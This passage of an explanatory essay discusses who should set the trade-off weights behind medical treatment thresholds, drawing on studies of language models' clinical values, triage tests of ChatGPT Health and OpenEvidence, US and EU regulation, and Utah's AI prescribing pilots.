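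In a similar example, Alur and colleagues (2024) sorted patients with bleeding into seven risk groups. They considered all 3⁷ = 2,187 policies that, for each group, admit everyone, discharge everyone or leave the decision to the doctor. They could then use outcomes to discard any policy that another matched or beat on all three of serious cases caught, unnecessary admissions and the share of decisions automated.

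The remaining policies still differed widely. One caught 99.7% of serious cases and admitted 77.0% of the other patients, exactly as the doctors did. Another caught 97.4% and admitted 53.6%. If 42% of patients have a serious problem, as in the full sample, switching to the policy with fewer admissions would miss about 10 more cases per 1,000 patients and avoid about 136 unnecessary admissions. The switch is worthwhile only for someone whose *k* is below about 14. As in the dialysis example, more data would make this break-even point more precise but could not show which weight is right.

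The same limit applies to Doctors B and C. Suppose each leaves 1,000 patients untreated, all with a 20% risk of having the disease. About 200 of each doctor's patients will turn out to have it, which shows that the risk was 20%. If C wrote down an estimate of 8%, the outcomes also show that C misread the risk. If neither doctor wrote down an estimate, a hospital would fault both if it judged them by a *k* of 7 and neither if it used a *k* of 3.

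## Who should set the trade-off weights

Outcomes don't determine whether *k* should be 3 or 7, so a person or an institution has to decide. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, describe a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90% of boys his age but has no known medical problem. Growth hormone might add 2 cm to his height, but it would require two years of daily injections and carry a small risk of side effects. The boy may think the treatment is worthwhile, but his doctor and his insurer may not. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same facts about the boy each time and told it to take the role of the doctor, the insurer or the parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025), it recommended the hormone in the doctor's role and produced a scientific rationale for refusing in the insurer's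 role.

### Patients

Patients have an obvious claim to set the weights, because they live with the result. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in 2019 that medical AI should be "value-flexible", meaning it should respond to each patient's goals. She warned that value judgments hidden in a system could return medicine to the days when doctors decided for their patients. In 2022, Jonathan Birch and colleagues similarly argued that a built-in threshold in diagnostic AI settles how many false alarms are as bad as one missed disease, even though patients differ on that.

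One way to ask patients how they weigh harms is the standard gamble, which Yu and colleagues describe. A patient chooses between living for some years in poor health and a gamble that gives the same number of years in good health with probability *p*, and death otherwise. The interviewer changes *p* until the patient has no preference between the two. If death counts as 100 units of harm, the poor health then counts as 100 × (1 − *p*). In the earlier choice between drugs X and Y, the break-even harm of permanent dialysis was 37.5 units, which corresponds to a *p* of 62.5%. A patient who settles at 70% should take X, and one who settles at 55% should take Y.

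The main objection to asking patients is that their answers depend on how the question is worded. Barbara McNeil and colleagues showed this in 1982 with a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was chosen by 18% of people who read the results as chances of survival and 44% of those who read the same results as chances of death. But experienced physicians were about as easily swayed as patients, so this is a weak reason to let doctors decide instead. It would be better to ask the question both ways and check whether the change in wording moves the answer across the break-even point.

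A harder problem is that some of the harm from a treatment choice falls on people other than the patient. Someone with a possible urinary infection has little reason to count the antibiotic resistance that a prescription encourages. When two patients need the same appointment, neither patient's trade-off weights can determine who should get it.

### Clinicians and their guidelines

The best argument for letting clinicians set the weight is that they know things a questionnaire misses, such as how frail the patient is or whether a refusal rests on a misunderstanding. But their weights may also reflect lawsuits and pay. Suppose a doctor would use a *k* of 7 if only the patient's interests mattered, but uses 14 for fear of being sued over a missed case. The doctor's treatment threshold falls from 12.5% to 6.7%, so a patient with an 8% risk now gets treatment. This benefits the doctor but raises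 the patient's expected harm, calculated with the weight of 7, from 0.56 to 0.92 units.

Professional guidelines make treatment depend less on who is on duty, and anyone can read and criticise them. They already contain trade-off weights, although few state them explicitly. For example, the 2% threshold for considering a heart-attack test implies a *k* of 49.

A uniform rule can do harm when skill varies, as a single cut-off would have done in the study of radiologists. This objection applies more to rules that ignore skill, by fixing how suspicious an image must look or how many patients a radiologist should diagnose, than to rules that fix only the trade-off weight, which let less accurate radiologists diagnose more patients. But fixing only the weight requires radiologists to know how reliable they are, and many may not.

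### Payers and public bodies

Money and hospital beds that go to one patient are not available to another, and no single patient or doctor sees all of these effects. A public body can weigh them and publish the limit it uses, such as $150,000 per life-year, so that people can challenge it.

But a payer may gain by refusing care. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes WISeR, a pilot in six American states in which AI systems help decide whether Medicare will approve a treatment in advance. The companies that supply the systems receive part of the savings from denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%, so the reviewers approved more than half of the requests the AI had not.

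This doesn't prove that the AI used the wrong weight or misread the requests. A system that approved only clear-cut cases and passed the rest to people would produce the same figures. Still, a contract that rewards denials gives the supplier a reason to prefer a high threshold, whatever threshold Medicare would defend in public. Harvard Magazine quotes Isaac Kohane, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, as estimating that a 3% fall in approvals across the system "could redirect billions".

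### Developers

If no one else sets the weights, developers do, because the system needs weights to recommend a treatment. They can at least test those weights on many thousands of cases before anyone uses them. But users didn't choose the developers and often can't find out which weights they set.

Even a simple equation can contain such a choice. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. The adjustment made the estimate more accurate, as its developers intended, but hospitals objected that it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant. A national task force then recommended an equation without it. Yu and colleagues use this history to show that choosing accuracy as the goal was a value judgment.

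Values can enter a language model at many more points. Developers choose the training text, write or commission example answers, and pay people to rank the model's outputs. Yu and colleagues note that OpenAI used only about 40 contractors for this when it built InstructGPT, an early model of this kind. OpenAI screened them for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups, but that screening is not a substitute for asking patients.

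### The weights in language models

Researchers have started to measure the values implicit in language models' medical advice. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) prepared 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. They presented every dilemma ten times to each of 12 models and once to each of 25 American physicians.

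The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the dilemmas neither option won more than 70% of their votes. In 82% of the dilemmas, the median model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten, and models were no less consistent where physicians disagreed. The models' written explanations usually mentioned considerations on both sides before reaching the same conclusion.

Each physician answered only once, so an individual doctor might be just as consistent as a model. The concern is that a single model, like a cloned policy that always takes the majority action, would give nearly all such patients the same advice, whichever side it took.

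Chandak and colleagues also estimated what the choices favoured. They labelled each option according to whether it promoted or violated four principles: respecting the patient's wishes (autonomy), doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. They then fitted this equation to each model's choices:

log odds of choosing an option = Σ (weight of a principle × the option's advantage on that principle)

When the four weights were rescaled to add up to 100%, autonomy's weight was 43.7% for the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% for GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The other eight models were within the range of most individual physicians.

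The method is related to maximum-entropy IRL and has a similar weakness, since a model that misread a case would appear to have unusual values. Using dilemmas where both options are reasonable reduces this problem. The labels are a more serious problem, because when other physicians relabelled the options, the top principle changed for six of the 12 models, although the order of the models by distance from the physicians stayed much the same. The evidence that some models are unusual is therefore better than the evidence about what any one model values most. The results also apply only to the versions tested, and developers have since released newer ones.

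In a narrower test of an explicit trade-off, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026, *What do LLMs value?*) asked five commercial models to judge which simulated patients with type 1 diabetes had better-controlled blood sugar. They compared the answers with the Glycemia Risk Index, a score that reflects clinicians' views of how bad different blood sugar levels are. The index weights time spent mildly low three times as heavily as time spent mildly high. Newer models' answers matched the index more closely than older models' did, but some weighted mild lows and mild highs differently than the index does.

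A high average agreement with the index can hide a difference in weights. Suppose one patient is mildly low 2% of the time and mildly high 20% of the time, and another is mildly low 6% and mildly high 10%. If mild lows count three times as much as mild highs, the first patient has the better score (26 against 28, where lower is better). If they count twice as much, the second patient has the better score (22 against 24). A model that used the lower ratio would still agree with the index about most pairs of patients, because the scores in most pairs differ by much more than two points.

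### Changing a model's priorities

If a model's default weights are wrong for a hospital, the hospital might try to change them by showing the model examples. Kohane (2024) tested this in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, using three models that are now long out of date. The models chose which of two patients should get an appointment first, and Kohane used his own choices as the standard. The table gives the agreement as kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

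| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini Advanced | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 mixed pairs, no examples | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| The same pairs, after 100 examples | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 20 pairs of clearly different severity, no examples | 0.60 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| The same 20 pairs, after 81 examples | 0.83 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| The 20 pairs with eye pain always first, no examples | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
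| The same, after examples | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

On the mixed pairs, examples brought GPT-4o closer to Kohane and moved the other two further away, though these changes were not much larger than the differences between repeated runs. The last two rows, where Kohane changed the standard so that patients with eye pain always came first, are more informative. The models could not have known this without examples, so the initial drop in agreement is unsurprising. But examples barely improved agreement, and for GPT-4o it fell.

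The experiment used three runs per model and one doctor's preferences, so it is weak evidence of how well current models can adapt. It does show why a hospital should test a model again after trying to change its priorities. Chandak and colleagues reviewed more recent work in their study of ethical dilemmas and concluded that the ability to steer models between values still seems limited.

### ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence

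ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for the public, and OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that searches the medical literature, seem to differ in how cautious they are. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same test to OpenEvidence. Three physicians had independently assigned the right level of urgency to each case, according to the AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*.

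| | ChatGPT Health | OpenEvidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies sent to less urgent care | 51.6% | 12.5% |
| Non-urgent cases sent to more urgent care | 64.8% | 68.0% |

Greater caution, rather than greater skill, could explain why OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies but raised only slightly more false alarms, because the two rows depend on different cut-offs. The advice had four levels, from staying at home to going to an emergency department. An emergency counts as missed if the advice is below the top level, while a non-urgent case counts as a false alarm if the advice is above the bottom level. A system could lower only its top cut-off and send many more people to emergency departments without changing the false-alarm row. Patients who need care soon but not immediately would be worse off, and neither row includes them.

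Other results are clearer evidence of error. When OpenEvidence received objective data such as test results, its missed emergencies fell from 25% to 0% and its false alarms from 78.7% to 57.8%, so missing information must have caused some of both kinds of error.

Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health was also much more likely to recommend less urgent care when a case included a remark playing down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). Such remarks had no detectable effect on OpenEvidence (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 1.88). Digital Health Insights reports that in one case of early respiratory failure, ChatGPT Health described the danger correctly but still advised the patient to wait. One of the paper's peer reviewers thought the missed emergencies probably reflected the model's training data.

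Some of the difference could still reflect a legitimate preference. A physician can ignore an overcautious suggestion from OpenEvidence, while a company whose service has millions of users might reasonably worry about filling emergency departments with healthy people. But no sensible weight would justify delaying care for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication that ChatGPT Health under-triaged. If each company published the risk at which its system is meant to recommend an emergency visit, testers could measure how often the system departs from that threshold.

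### Measuring and labelling values

*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international study of how professionals and members of the public make clinical decisions, and how they think people should make them. Harvard Magazine reports that the project aims to compare models with communities in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States. When asked whether a model's ethics should vary by ZIP code, Kohane said that developers can and should adjust models to local differences.

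A model that learns from what people do may not learn what they think is right. If a rural clinic refers few patients to a cardiologist because the nearest one is six hours away, a model adjusted to its decisions would keep recommending few referrals even after a cardiologist started practicing nearby. Asking people what they would want if care were available could prevent this.

A related proposal would require less data. A paper led by Kohane in NEJM AI suggests labels that reveal the priorities in clinical AI tools, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. *Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* explains that the label, called Values In the Model, would report how a system behaves on a library of cases in which the decision depends on values. A hospital might learn, for instance, that a model's choices usually match those of most insurers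 and conflict with those of most patients.

Basu (2026) points out in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* that nobody had data to fill in such labels, and began to collect some by testing how models respond when patients state what they value. The relabelling problem in the study of ethical dilemmas suggests keeping the labels concrete. People who disagree about which principle discharge promotes could still agree that a model "recommends discharge in 9 of these 10 cases", but they might not agree that it "puts autonomy first". For a tool that estimates risk, the label could be a single number, the risk at which it raises an alert. A hospital that knows this threshold is 5% can work out that the alert suits a weight of 19.

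### What regulators require

US rules are moving away from requiring disclosure. Since January 2025, certified health record software has had to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers, including who paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and what its known risks are. In October 2026, the federal office for health information technology (ONC) removed this requirement in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), effective December 28. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that developers also no longer have to manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification.

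ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that the duty discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and anti-discrimination rules. However, the FDA doesn't review many of these algorithms. Nonalgorithmic agrees about the clinicians but says the main readers were the hospital committees that buy and monitor the algorithms. It advises hospitals to demand the same 31 facts in their contracts.

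The old list would not have settled the weights anyway, because it covered a tool's purpose, data and performance, but not how many false alarms the developer would accept to avoid one missed case. Since 2016, the FDA has invited companies to submit evidence about patients' preferences with some medical device applications, but does not require it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer. As adopted in 2024, it treats many medical devices that use AI as high-risk, and it requires developers of high-risk systems to document what each system is designed to optimise for. But this requirement does not yet apply to medical devices, and the documentation is for regulators and assessment bodies, not patients. Users receive instructions that cover accuracy and known limitations, but they may not be able to work out a weight from them.

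### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A regulator can also limit a system's actions without choosing a weight. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments from photographs and a medical history. Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne and that a doctor takes the severe and complex cases. The system can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. This limit excludes isotretinoin, an oral drug that can cause severe birth defects.

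Physicians check the first 100 prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy, review several hundred more afterwards, and then look at a sample. Nolla sends the state monthly reports. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state negotiates the list of drugs, the eligible patients and when a system must hand over to a person. A company can propose its own safety benchmarks, but the state has to approve them.

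These limits work even if nobody knows the system's trade-off weight. With only mild treatments available, a badly chosen weight can do much less damage. But the trade-off remains, because the system gives each patient a severity score and someone still has to decide the score at which a case is too serious for it. Refusing to prescribe can also do harm if a patient who can't get an appointment goes untreated.

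The choice of benchmark can reintroduce a trade-off weight. In another Utah pilot, the company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This test is sensible for routine renewals, where physicians should rarely disagree, but it would be a poor one near a treatment threshold. In the earlier example where Doctors A and B disagreed on 10% of patients, a system that perfectly applied A's weight would agree with B only 90% of the time, and would fail if B were the reviewer.

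Utah has also had to decide who sets the limits. In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board objected that nobody had consulted it about an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The board recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. State officials told KSL that board members did help develop the acne pilot.

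### Setting different weights at different levels

Since each claimant is best placed to judge a different harm, one compromise is to divide the weight between them. Antibiotics are a good test. Let an unnecessary prescription harm the patient by 1 unit and a missed infection by *k* units, as before. Every prescription also harms other people by *s* units through resistance, whether or not the patient was infected. Treating is then better when *kp* > (1 − *p*) + *s*, which gives a new threshold:

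treat when *p* > (1 + *s*)/(1 + *k*)

The patient can choose *k* with a doctor's help, and a public body can choose *s*.

| Patient's weight (*k*) | Threshold if *s* = 0 | Threshold if *s* = 0.4 | Threshold if *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| 3 | 25% | 35% | 50% |

The public body can discourage prescriptions without claiming to know how much a patient fears a missed infection, and the patient's choice still changes the threshold. The public body and the patient can still disagree. A patient with a 20% risk and a *k* of 7 gets treatment if *s* is below 0.6 and not if it is above. But the dispute is now about how much harm resistance does to other people, which researchers can study, and a public body can defend its estimate.

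The compromise works less well if several parties adjust the threshold for the same harm. Suppose a guideline sets a threshold of 12.5%. A hospital worried about lawsuits halves it to 6.25%, and the developer halves it again to be safe. The threshold is now about 3.1%, which implies a *k* of 31, although no one chose that number. Only one party should therefore be responsible for each harm, and the system should display the final threshold.

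A regulator could also set outer limits, such as allowing only weights from 3 to 7. This would stop a developer from selling a system with a *k* of 0.5, but it would overrule a well-informed patient with a *k* of 10 whose risk was between 9.1% and 12.5%. Wide limits seem better where the harm falls mostly on the patient, and narrow ones where it falls on other people.

Language models don't fit this scheme well because they have no setting for *k* or *s*. Chandak and colleagues suggest that clinicians could consult several models with different priorities, but someone would have to choose the models and decide how to combine their recommendations. A developer could instead have the language model discuss the options with the patient and pass the patient's answers to a separate calculator with explicit weights.

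Any version of the compromise also depends on accurate risk estimates. If a system misjudged risks as Doctor C does, the patient with a 20% risk would go untreated at every weight from 3 to 7, no matter how carefully the patient, the hospital and the regulator had chosen the weight.
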